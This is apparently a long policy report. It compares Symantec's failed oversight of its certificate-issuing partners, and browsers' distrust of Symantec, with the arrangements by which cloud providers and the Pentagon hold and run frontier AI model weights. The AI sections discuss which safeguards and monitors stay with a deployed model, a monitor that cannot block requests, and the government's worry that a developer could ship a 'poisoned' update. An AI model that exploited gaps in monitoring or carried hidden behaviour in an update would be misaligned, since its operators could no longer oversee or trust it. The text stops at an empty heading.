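Symantec admitted that neither it nor KPMG, its auditor, had noticed that some of the required audits were missing. KPMG's reports for 2016 contained no qualification about the registration authorities (RAs), although Symantec learned of the problems at two of them, Certsuperior and Certisur, that year. Symantec did mention deficiencies in the RA programme in a covering letter to the browser makers.

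A browser maker that relied on Symantec's audit could therefore learn only whether Symantec had collected audits done by others. Each report could be accurate within its scope and still leave the browser maker with no information about how an RA handled an order.

### The earlier test certificates

An earlier scandal over test certificates had involved Symantec's own staff. In September 2015 Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's knowledge. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations.

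Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more questionable certificates in the public logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. It had begun issuing such certificates in 2009.

Symantec gave three causes. Most of the certificates were tests for unregistered domains, which the company had kept issuing after a rule change in April 2014 prohibited them. Some quality-assurance staff had access to old tools that let them obtain certificates without review. The staff responsible for checking applicants had also skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. Symantec dismissed three employees, restricted the tools and retrained the people who had used them. It announced that test certificates would from then on go through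 the same checks as commercial ones.

Symantec did not extend the retraining to the RAs because, it said, the problem "pertained to a tool they could not access". The RAs did lack access to the tool, but it was only part of the problem. Symantec's own checkers had also treated a test as a reason to skip the rules, and an RA's checkers could do the same. About a year after the scandal, CrossCert launched its trial service.

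It is hard to say whether training would have prevented this. CrossCert's staff had already passed exams on the rules, and its managers authorised the overrides anyway. If those managers had been told bluntly that Symantec had just dismissed three people over test certificates, they might have reconsidered, or at least asked Symantec first.

Two other measures from 2015 did apply to the RAs. Symantec began flagging likely test certificates in all orders, including theirs. Google required Symantec to put all its new certificates in the public logs from 1 June 2016. CrossCert issued 106 of the 127 certificates after that date. The logs could not stop CrossCert from issuing them, but they let Ayer find them without relying on CrossCert, Symantec or any auditor.

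### Could Symantec blame its auditors?

Symantec said it had done what the industry expected by training the RAs, testing them every year and collecting their audits. Ernst & Young had given CrossCert a clean report without disclosing that its audit left out some of the CAs. The test certificates fell outside the audited year. Symantec said it had at least one clean audit for each of the other RAs and no evidence of bad certificates from them.

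Gervase Markham, who handled the case for Mozilla, took this argument seriously. He wrote that Symantec was essentially claiming that it did not know, and that the question was "whether that lack of knowledge amounts to negligence" (Markham, 2017). He invited the mailing list to comment.

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA remains fully responsible for work it delegates. Symantec was therefore responsible for its RAs' failures, even though it could share the cost of those failures with them by contract.

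Mozilla concluded that Symantec should have known. The audits had visible faults, so Symantec could not reasonably say that its auditors had misled it. One report described an RA in disarray, another covered only some of the CAs in use, and a third RA had never taken the relevant audit. Symantec could have found most of this by reading the reports and comparing them with its own records. Mozilla wrote that Symantec's claim of oversight "rings fairly hollow" and attributed it to luck that the other RAs had not done what CrossCert did.

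This seems right, although Symantec was not the only reader of the audit reports to miss problems. CrossCert's report was public, and any browser maker could have seen the mismatch in its list of CAs. Mozilla acknowledged that it had not objected to the failures listed in Symantec's own 2015 audits when it received those audits. But only Symantec had the override logs and knew which CAs it had opened to CrossCert.

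In January, Symantec promised to investigate why it had not detected the problem before someone else reported it. When people on the mailing list asked when it would publish the results, Symantec replied that it was "suspending any further investigation" because it had decided to close the RA programme and recheck the certificates.

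## Why did browsers withdraw trust, and what did they require instead?

On 23 March 2017 Ryan Sleevi of the Google Chrome team proposed that Chrome should gradually stop accepting Symantec's certificates. He argued mainly that Symantec had given at least four outside companies the power to issue certificates through its systems and had not supervised them properly. When Symantec saw evidence of their failures, it did not disclose them promptly or recognise how serious they were. The Chrome team added that the failures had gone on for years and were "trivially identifiable" from public information or from what Symantec itself had shared.

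Symantec's behaviour during the investigation also counted against it. Symantec took more than a month to make a full disclosure, and Google complained that it gave important information only in reply to specific questions. Google had already imposed compulsory logging because of the 2015 scandal over test certificates.

eWEEK's *Google Threatens to Distrust Symantec SSL/TLS Certificates* reports that Symantec called Google's claims "irresponsible" and complained that Google had singled it out over an incident that involved several CAs. Ayer's list did include other CAs' certificates. But Google's main charge was that Symantec had failed to supervise its partners, and other companies' mistakes did not rebut that.

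### More than the RAs

Symantec had announced the end of the RA programme in February, a reaction that Mozilla described as "swift and comprehensive". If the RAs had been the only problem, Symantec could have argued that it had already solved it.

Mozilla objected to much more. *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 21 April 2017) rated six of Symantec's failures as major. Five concerned power that Symantec had given to outsiders: CrossCert's bad certificates, the RAs' poor audits, the missing audits in the GeoRoot programme, UniCredit's rule-breaking and the signature for the US Federal Bridge. The sixth was the test certificates that Symantec's own staff issued from 2009 to 2015.

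Most of the lesser failures were Symantec's own too. From January 2016, CAs could no longer issue certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, but Symantec issued five that month. Its software checked for SHA-1 early in each order, and these five orders had passed that stage before Symantec switched the check on. In February, a flaw elsewhere in the system let a customer change a pending order to SHA-1. Mozilla was troubled that the first mistake had not prompted Symantec to look for the second. Symantec's audits for 2015 also listed employees who could issue certificates without authorisation, and system logs that nobody had reviewed.

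Google put more weight on these internal failures than Mozilla did. According to *Google's past discussions with Symantec* (Sleevi, 2017), Google staff met Symantec's leaders in April and told them that the problems involved Symantec's employees and infrastructure as well as its RAs. Closing the RA programme was therefore not enough for Google, which no longer trusted Symantec to do the checking itself.

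### Why Google did not act at once

Browser makers had abruptly stopped trusting DigiNotar in 2011. On Mozilla's list, David Ross recalled that "the world did not end", and Jakob Bohm replied that DigiNotar had served a single country.

Symantec was far larger, and Google thought immediate distrust would be too disruptive, even though Symantec's share of valid certificates had fallen from above 30 percent in January 2015. Firefox data showed that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42 percent of the browser's certificate checks. Google thought this figure greatly overstated the likely damage, because busy sites were counted many times and often replaced their certificates automatically.

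Sudden distrust can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Website owners have to find a new CA in a hurry, and until they do, their visitors see so many warnings that they learn to ignore them. If only one browser rejects the certificates, people tend to blame the browser. Switching was harder for some sites because Symantec had bought several of the oldest CAs, whose roots were built into old devices that might not recognise a newer company's certificates.

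Google's March plan was therefore to shorten the lifetimes of Symantec certificates, meaning the time between each certificate's start and end dates. Chrome 59, due in June 2017, would reject Symantec certificates that lasted longer than 33 months. Later releases would lower the limit in steps to nine months in Chrome 64, early in 2018. For newly issued certificates, the nine-month limit would apply sooner, from Chrome 61, due in September 2017. This would limit how long any new mistake could do harm, and if Google later had to take stronger action, every site using a Symantec certificate would already be due for a new one within nine months. Chrome would also stop giving Symantec's EV certificates their special display for at least a year.

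Website owners disliked the plan. One asked how he was supposed to figure out when his site would stop working, and others accused Google of punishing Symantec's customers for Symantec's mistakes. A more basic weakness was that Symantec would go on checking applicants and signing certificates. A certificate issued to the wrong person would expire sooner, but nothing in the plan made Symantec less likely to issue it.

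On 26 April Symantec counter-proposed that outside auditors examine all its active EV certificates and its rechecking of the RAs' certificates. It also promised quarterly audits, optional three-month certificates, and a new check of domain control after nine months for any longer certificate. It warned that some customers had built devices and apps that accepted only certificates under a Symantec root, and that some large organisations would need months or even years just to plan a move.

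These dependencies were probably real, but the proposal relied heavily on audits, which had already failed. One reader of Mozilla's list asked why anyone should be satisfied with "more audits" and a "promise to do better". Richard Wang of WoSign, a CA that browser makers had recently distrusted, supported Symantec. He wrote that WoSign had spent almost six months replacing its customers' certificates and still had not finished.

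### Another company to issue the certificates

By then Google had privately proposed a different solution. On 18 April it wrote to Symantec's chief executive and chief technology officer, suggesting that one or more established CAs take over the checking and signing. Sleevi published most of the message nine days later, after Symantec had announced a plan that did not include this idea. Google made the idea central to its revised plan of 19 May, in which it called a CA that took over this work a Managed CA. Markham (2017) passed the plan on to Mozilla's list in *Google Plan for Symantec posted*.

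A customer could still order from Symantec. Symantec would pass the order to the Managed CA, which would check the applicant and sign the certificate with its own key. Symantec would certify that key with one of its old roots, so that old devices would accept the certificate. Newer versions of Chrome would have a list of the Managed CAs' keys, and could accept certificates signed with those keys while rejecting all others that relied on Symantec's roots.

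This put Symantec in roughly the position that Xolphin, its processing agent, had once held. Symantec could collect and forward an applicant's documents but was not allowed to verify anything in them. The ban also covered Symantec's affiliates.

Google wanted an operator with a record it could judge. The company had to be unaffiliated with Symantec, and Android and Chrome OS must have trusted its own roots for at least two years. It also had to accept full responsibility, so misissuing a certificate for one of Symantec's customers would count as misissuance by all its other CAs, and a mistake elsewhere in its business would count against the Managed CA. Symantec had to accept responsibility for the Managed CA's certificates as well, because browsers would accept them based on Symantec's roots.

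The Managed CA was not allowed to use outsiders to check who controlled a domain or a network address. It was also not allowed to sign certificates for any CA that Symantec ran. Without the second rule, Symantec's old system could have regained browsers' trust through the new one.

The audit conditions were unusually detailed. The first audit had to cover the creation of the operator's keys, and the report was due within 90 days of the first certificate. Each audit could cover at most 90 days in the first year, six months in the second, and a year after that. The audited periods could have no gaps between them, and the operator had to publish every report.

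Sleevi had told Symantec that a company can game an audit by narrowing its scope. Google's plan therefore required each audit to cover all the criteria and every place the keys were kept. If the auditors left out a task because the operator did not perform it, the report had to confirm that no other organisation performed it either. Symantec's audits would have failed this test because its auditors left the RAs' work to other auditors.

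Google allowed time for the change under the May plan. The Managed CA would begin issuing certificates on 8 August 2017 but could at first reuse Symantec's old checks. It would have to check domains itself from 1 November and do all the checking from 1 February 2018. A certificate that relied on an old check could last no more than 13 months. Each certificate would also carry a code showing which checks the Managed CA had redone. Nobody had been able to tell from a certificate whether CrossCert had approved it, and the codes would prevent similar confusion.

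In return, Symantec's customers could keep EV certificates and get long-lived ones once the Managed CA had done all the checks. Symantec said this proposal was less disruptive than the earlier proposals.

### Did the remedy repeat the mistake?

Kathleen Wilson, whose approval Markham needed for Mozilla's position, was "not sold on the idea". Her most serious concerns were about Symantec's outside RAs and subordinate CAs, and Google now wanted to give the work to another outside company. She thought it would be safer for Symantec to hire more people and do the checking itself, with extra audits if necessary. Bohm had been making the same argument. Michael Casadevall, another participant, also objected that Google's plan would add to the problem it was meant to fix.

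Markham's ranking gave Wilson some support, since five of the six major failures involved outsiders. There was also a commercial risk because Symantec would choose and pay the Managed CA. One commenter worried that the money might make the operator subservient to Symantec.

But in the sixth major failure, Symantec's own checkers had skipped steps when colleagues asked for test certificates, which was evidence against leaving the checking to Symantec. Sleevi cited that incident in his reply to Wilson on 23 May, along with the EV certificates that RAs had issued without the proper audit and a batch of SHA-1 certificates that Symantec's staff had accidentally signed when they were only supposed to prepare drafts. He called extra audits "demonstrably insufficient" as a safeguard.

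Wilson's suggestion also had a problem. Rob Stradling, who worked for the rival CA Comodo, asked whether she meant that Symantec would check applicants and trigger issuance while another company signed the certificates. Markham thought she did. Symantec would then have been an RA, as CrossCert had been, and the new CA would have had to supervise it.

Like CrossCert, a Managed CA was a company outside Symantec, but it would both check certificate requests and sign the certificates, so it would not have to rely on another company's checks. Browsers could recognise its certificates and reject them without rejecting anyone else's. CrossCert's certificates had been mixed in with Symantec's, so browser makers could hardly punish CrossCert without punishing Symantec. A Managed CA also had its own certificate business to lose.

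Google's plan was the safer of the two, but it still depended on how well the operator managed its own partners. DigiCert, which eventually became the operator, had inherited several outside subordinate CAs from Verizon and was still sorting them out in April 2017. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert reported that an outside subordinate CA for the engineering company ABB was supposed to issue certificates only for certain names, but somebody had set up the restriction incorrectly and left a gap.

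Mozilla had little room to choose differently. Markham told Wilson that if Google insisted on a condition, Symantec would have to meet it whether or not Mozilla agreed.

### How the dates slipped

On 12 June Symantec told Mozilla that it could not meet the August date. It was still asking possible partners how long the work would take. It defended its own checkers by quoting Wilson's words "better/safer", and argued that its review of the RAs' certificates had found 96 percent fully satisfactory, with mostly clerical errors in the rest.

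In *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, Markham (2017) forwarded the final plan that Google had announced on 27 July. The Managed CA would start on 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, when compulsory logging began. Chrome 70, due that October, would reject all other certificates from Symantec's old system. Google had considered earlier releases for the first rejection but decided they gave website owners too little notice or fell too close to the end of the year, when many companies avoid changing their systems.

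Mozilla had wanted to reject the older certificates on 1 December 2017. Alex Gaynor, a participant on its mailing list, argued that four months was plenty of time to replace a certificate and that a CA should not benefit from dragging out an investigation. Eric Mill accused Symantec of using "hardball tactics" to win better terms. J.C. Jones also wanted to move faster but saw little benefit in Firefox going first, because Chrome's many users would remain exposed until April. On 1 August Mozilla agreed to match Google's dates but said it would have preferred an earlier date.

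Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the plan. Firefox followed a little later.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | Cut-off for Symantec's old system; Chrome 65 and later versions reject certificates it issued after this date |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 rejects Symantec certificates from before 1 June 2016 |
| 9 May 2018 | Firefox 60 does the same |
| October 2018 | Chrome 70 begins to reject all certificates from the old system, reaching its users over several weeks |
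| 11 December 2018 | Firefox 64 does the same |

The first step went smoothly. In early March 2018, about 1 percent of websites would have stopped working in Firefox 60, but by its release Mozilla put the figure below 0.15 percent.

Mozilla had planned the second step for Firefox 63 in October 2018. That month it found that well over 1 percent of the million most popular sites still used certificates that Firefox was about to reject, even though replacements were free. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* acknowledged that waiting carried extra risk but judged that breaking so many sites would be worse for users. Mozilla moved the change to Firefox 64, released on 11 December, according to its *Firefox Release Notes* (2018).

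Almost 21 months had passed since Google's first announcement. Symantec's size had greatly delayed the loss of trust in its certificates but had not prevented it.

### The sale to DigiCert

In its May plan, Google assumed that Symantec would build a new system, apply to have new roots accepted and eventually issue certificates itself again. Symantec chose to leave the business instead. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), published on 11 September, reported that Symantec had picked DigiCert to run the Managed CA and intended to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business. Microsoft later noted that DigiCert completed the purchase in 2017.

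DigiCert was a natural choice because Sleevi had cited it to Symantec in April as a CA that responded well to its own mistakes. Wilson had been troubled that one company would do the checking while another owned the business, and the sale put both under DigiCert. As a result, nobody learned whether a Managed CA could have stayed independent of Symantec while Symantec was paying it.

When Mozilla accepted Google's dates, it warned that a change of ownership would not be a reason to renegotiate them. Otherwise a CA in trouble could have escaped the consequences by selling its roots to a company in good standing. DigiCert's *Our Latest Symantec Distrust Guidance* explains that DigiCert gave customers free replacement certificates under its own roots. The old roots lost browsers' trust on the agreed terms.

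### The exemption for Google and Apple

Google and Mozilla exempted a few CAs under Symantec's roots from the loss of trust. In a private message of 18 April, Google had already exempted the subordinate CAs that GeoRoot customers ran independently, and Mozilla adopted a similar exemption in October. Markham (2017), in *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots*, counted eight such CAs, one belonging to Google and seven to Apple.

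Mozilla's reasons were that nobody had questioned how these two companies ran their CAs and that a year was too short for them to move. Some of their products might accept only certificates under a Symantec root, and they might have to test many devices with any new supplier.

Mozilla feared that if it temporarily added the eight CAs to its list of trusted roots, the listing would become permanent. It preferred to keep three of Symantec's roots on the list and add code to Firefox that rejected everything beneath them except those eight. One participant warned that other software copies Mozilla's list, and that any software copying the roots without the code would go on trusting certificates that Firefox rejected. Mozilla also wanted Google and Apple to get signatures from more than one CA, so that they would not depend on a single company again.

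Google was judging a company that vouched for Google's own certificates. People noticed this as soon as Google announced the March plan, and several asked whether Google's sites would be affected. Tune The Web called the situation ironic. On the Let's Encrypt forum, where sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, had posted the news, one user joked about wearing a "tin foil hat" and wondered whether Google was acting because it was starting its own CA. Another thought Symantec's rule-breaking was a more likely explanation.

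Google had a conflict of interest. It helped write an exemption that covered its own CA, and it stood to gain if a large CA weakened just as Google was entering the business. But there is little sign that this decided the outcome. Mozilla did its own investigation and reached similar conclusions about Symantec's supervision. The exemption helped Apple, a competitor, more than it helped Google. And in July Google gave Symantec's older certificates several months longer than Mozilla wanted to, which seems unlikely if Google was trying to damage a rival.

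### Capability and responsibility

Mozilla based its decisions on two principles that apply beyond Symantec. The first is that it regulates a CA according to what the CA can do, whatever its owner intends. A subordinate CA that can issue website certificates must either pass the proper audits or be technically prevented from issuing them.

Mozilla nearly failed to hold Symantec to the audit requirement it had applied to DigiCert. In April 2017 Markham dropped his complaint about two Symantec intermediates that served government contractors and agencies, after Symantec produced more audits. Sleevi objected that these were the wrong audits. He pointed out that Mozilla had recently made DigiCert's Belgian subordinate CAs undergo an audit against the Baseline Requirements just to confirm that they had issued no website certificates. But Symantec's published rules for its own intermediates allowed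 certificates that would work on a website. Markham reinstated the complaint on 25 April.

The principle burdens even organisations that have done nothing wrong and plan nothing wrong, which can seem harsh. It applies to them because outsiders cannot observe a CA's intentions, which can change when the CA gets a new manager or an unusual request. Browsers cannot take intentions into account either, since they accept any certificate with a valid chain, whatever its issuer meant it for.

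The other principle is that a CA remains fully responsible for the tasks it delegates. Mozilla applied this to the US Federal Bridge even though Symantec could not control what the government's CAs issued. Because Symantec's signature made browsers accept the government's certificates, Mozilla held that Symantec was technically responsible for all of them, including any that broke the rules.

Responsibility of this kind gives a CA a reason to be careful about whom it vouches for, but no control afterwards. Browser makers therefore also restricted what a CA may delegate. In April 2017, Google proposed barring the Managed CA from using outsiders for domain checks, and that ban has applied to every CA since August 2017. The Baseline Requirements in force in 2026 still let a Delegated Third Party do other identity checks, but Chrome's current policy holds the CA responsible for them.

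Under this rule, Symantec's own check would have stopped CrossCert's order for dev119money.com. But an RA could still confirm the organisation's name, so the rule might not have caught the certificates where CrossCert's staff had typed "test" in that field.

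## Who besides the developer holds or runs frontier model weights?

Mozilla judged certificate authorities by what they could do. Judging an AI developer's partners the same way requires knowing four things about each partner: who holds the weights, who can run the model, who can change the model or its safeguards, and what the developer can still see. In late 2026 the answers vary widely, even between partners that offer the same model.

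Cloud providers are the most open about their arrangements for holding or running model weights, because their customers want to know who will handle their data. The best account of a government's arrangement comes from a lawsuit.

### Two ways to buy Claude from Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through two services, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. According to AWS's documentation, AWS operates Bedrock and Anthropic operates Claude Platform. Anthropic says that it manages the infrastructure that runs the models on Claude Platform and that AWS handles logins and billing, which AWS can do without a copy of the weights.

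Bedrock gives AWS far more power. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, a guide for programmers, states that Claude runs there on machines that AWS manages and Anthropic's staff cannot access. AWS therefore holds the weights.

*Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, a question on Amazon's support forum AWS re:Post, quotes an older description of how model weights reached Bedrock. Each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock could call the models in that account, but the developer could not use the account to access Bedrock and could not read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts.

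AWS has since built new software, called Mantle, to run models on Bedrock. AWS and Anthropic both advertise Mantle's "zero operator access", but they mean different operators. In Anthropic's guide, the operators are Anthropic's staff. In AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, they are AWS's own operators, who have no technical means of reaching customers' data. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the company's chief information security officer, also credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but she does not describe that protection.

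Even if all of this is true, AWS still has custody of the weights. It designed Mantle and controls the machines, so Anthropic depends on AWS to keep the protections in place. Anthropic's guide covers only Mantle, but Bedrock serves the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, by another route.

AWS sets the conditions for using each Claude model on Bedrock. Several models are open to every customer, but customers must pass verification to use Mythos, a line of models with strong cybersecurity abilities. AWS restricted the first version further, to a list of approved organisations, with priority for companies that much of the internet depends on and for maintainers of open-source software (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

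Anthropic keeps a little control over customers. A Bedrock customer can request up to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) of input per minute without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic must approve anything larger. Anthropic also requires first-time customers to submit a form describing how they plan to use the model. But AWS grants access as soon as a customer submits the form, and customers who reach Claude through Mantle do not have to fill it in. The form therefore does little to keep anyone out, though it may help with a later investigation.

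Anthropic trains the models, and AWS has helped with the safeguards. Herzog wrote that her company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, helped Anthropic improve the protections on Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos. When a request triggers those protections, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Herzog did not say whether AWS could turn the protections off on its own.

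### What Anthropic can see on Bedrock

For a long time AWS could tell customers that a model's developer would see none of their data. In its post about Mantle, AWS wrote that developers "have no mechanism to access customer data" because the models run in an account that only Amazon can access.

Fable 5 brought an exception. Before customers can use it or a Mythos-class model through Mantle, they must agree to let AWS share their prompts and the model's outputs with Anthropic, which can keep them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. The security firm Securosis objected in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that AWS had given no warning, and that anyone with the right key could switch on sharing for a whole account before the customer's security team had heard of it.

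The complaint about the lack of warning seems fair. But without the data AWS shares, Anthropic would know almost nothing about how people use its most capable models on Amazon's machines. Even with that data, Anthropic sees only what AWS passes on, and it couldn't tell from the prompts whether someone had copied the weights.

A model can disappear from a partner's service quickly, as happened in June 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, recounts that on 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it could not easily comply any other way. The suspension reached Bedrock too, since Herzog's post announced that Fable 5 would return there the next day. Customers could see that Fable 5 was gone, but they could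 not tell whether AWS still had the weights.

### Claude on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its service for building with AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two versions that customers can choose between, one hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and one hosted by Anthropic. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Microsoft's infrastructure receives the request and runs the model in the Azure version, while Anthropic's infrastructure does both in the other version and the customer's data may leave Azure.

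On Azure, unlike on Bedrock, Anthropic operates the model itself, using Microsoft's hardware. This makes it hard to say who has custody of the weights, since they must be on Microsoft's processors while the model is running. Whether a Microsoft engineer could copy them depends on how the companies divide control of those machines, which Anthropic's announcement does not explain.

Anthropic can see more on Foundry than it traditionally could on Bedrock, because it processes the prompts and outputs itself in both versions. InfoQ (2026) reports, from Microsoft's documentation, that automatic safeguards can flag material for Anthropic's trust and safety staff to review, so some data can leave Azure even when the customer has chosen the Azure version. InfoQ also quotes a consultant who wrote that a large Dutch bank bars its staff from using Claude through Foundry for this reason.

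Like Securosis, the bank wanted the developer to stay out of customers' data. Such customers are often protecting other people's secrets, so they have good reason to insist. But each time a developer agrees, it loses one way to notice misuse. Developers are therefore under commercial pressure to know less about what happens on their partners' machines.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft and Amazon

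Microsoft's position with OpenAI is stronger than its position with Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April that gives it a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". The licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms.

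A licence is permission to use something, so these terms do not establish where the weights are or who controls the machines. The announcement also does not specify whether Microsoft may retrain the models or loosen their safeguards, or what OpenAI can see when Microsoft runs them. Microsoft does differ from an ordinary customer, because a licence with years left to run is harder to withdraw than a user's account. OpenAI must also share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, and Microsoft is a major shareholder, so OpenAI would be disciplining one of its owners if it ever needed to act against Microsoft over security.

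The agreement also freed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud provider, and OpenAI already had arrangements with several. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) lists a 2025 deal to run OpenAI's services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, AWS became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

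These deals differ in how much power they give the cloud company. A developer that rents computers may run its own software on them, as Anthropic does on Azure, while a distributor may run the model for its own customers. In both cases, a working copy of the weights must be present wherever the model runs, so each new host is another place the developer must protect.

In August 2026, two of OpenAI's cybersecurity offerings became available to eligible customers on AWS's Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for security work. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. AWS's own security teams use both to analyse source code and find vulnerabilities. Some of the people using these models therefore work for the company that runs them, though a cloud company has a legitimate reason to use them because it has a lot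 of code to defend.

### Claude in the Pentagon's networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The department got the model through Anthropic's partners.

The department and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 because the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from supplying the department's sensitive systems. Anthropic sued, and to defend itself it had to describe what it can do to a model the military already has.

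*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told the court on 20 March that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". Anthropic made the same argument to a federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April. In its 96-page filing, which Newsday reported on, the company argued that it cannot manipulate Claude in classified Pentagon networks. It also told the court that it had no "kill switch", according to *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

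The government ultimately did not contest the main technical facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This matters because a company that wants to keep its customers has an incentive to deny that it could switch off their tools.

Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it gives the model to the department or a main contractor. It cannot then access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

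The department, its contractors or their cloud providers therefore hold the weights. Lin did not need to establish which of them controls each machine.

### Which safeguards stay with the model

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and making users agree to a usage policy. Lin's order shows how much weaker this protection is in Claude Gov.

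A model's training goes with its weights, but most of the monitoring does not. Claude Gov's monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans therefore depended on the department to obey it and to notice any violations.

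By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. An agency blocked by a developer's safeguards has to ask the developer for help. This is inconvenient for the agency but keeps the developer informed.

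Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it had to rely on other people to tell it how its model was being used. It did sometimes hear about military use. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the contractor, from press reports in the court record, as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The government treated the question as a warning sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

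### The government's account

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the memorandum that justified the label. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off.

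Ramasamy issued his denial three days later. In his next statement, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and that its access to a running model was "not DoW's true concern".

The later argument is better than the earlier one. Anthropic cannot change the installed model, but it makes the next one, and a customer who tests a model with prompts could miss behaviour that those prompts do not trigger. However, the District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could also try to hide something in an update. The government had not explained why its own tests would fail to catch it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

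Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's prohibitions. The department might well find that intolerable in a war, but calling would have been a contractual duty, and Claude would have kept working if the department had ignored it.

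Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. A month later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic under a different law. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer to the point about the kill switch, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that law without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product.

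The two courts disagreed more about the law than about the technology. Neither found that Anthropic could remotely switch off Claude on a classified network, but the appeals court accepted that Anthropic could decide what the next model would be like.

The appeals court's ruling leaves the department's exclusion of Claude in force under one of the two laws, while Lin set aside the designation under the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,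 expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

### A developer that could not check

The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having too much control, whereas Symantec got into trouble for having too little control over its partners. MeriTalk reported that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

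A military has sound reasons not to let a supplier read its classified prompts or interrupt its operations. But Anthropic's best defence in court, that it could not see or stop anything, also means that it would not notice if someone in those networks misused Claude or copied the weights. Only the department, its contractors and their cloud providers could detect that.

Because of the dispute, the department ordered its staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A developer would most want to check on its model in this situation, but Anthropic lacks the access to confirm that staff have taken the model out of service or destroyed every copy of its weights.

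### Governments that test models

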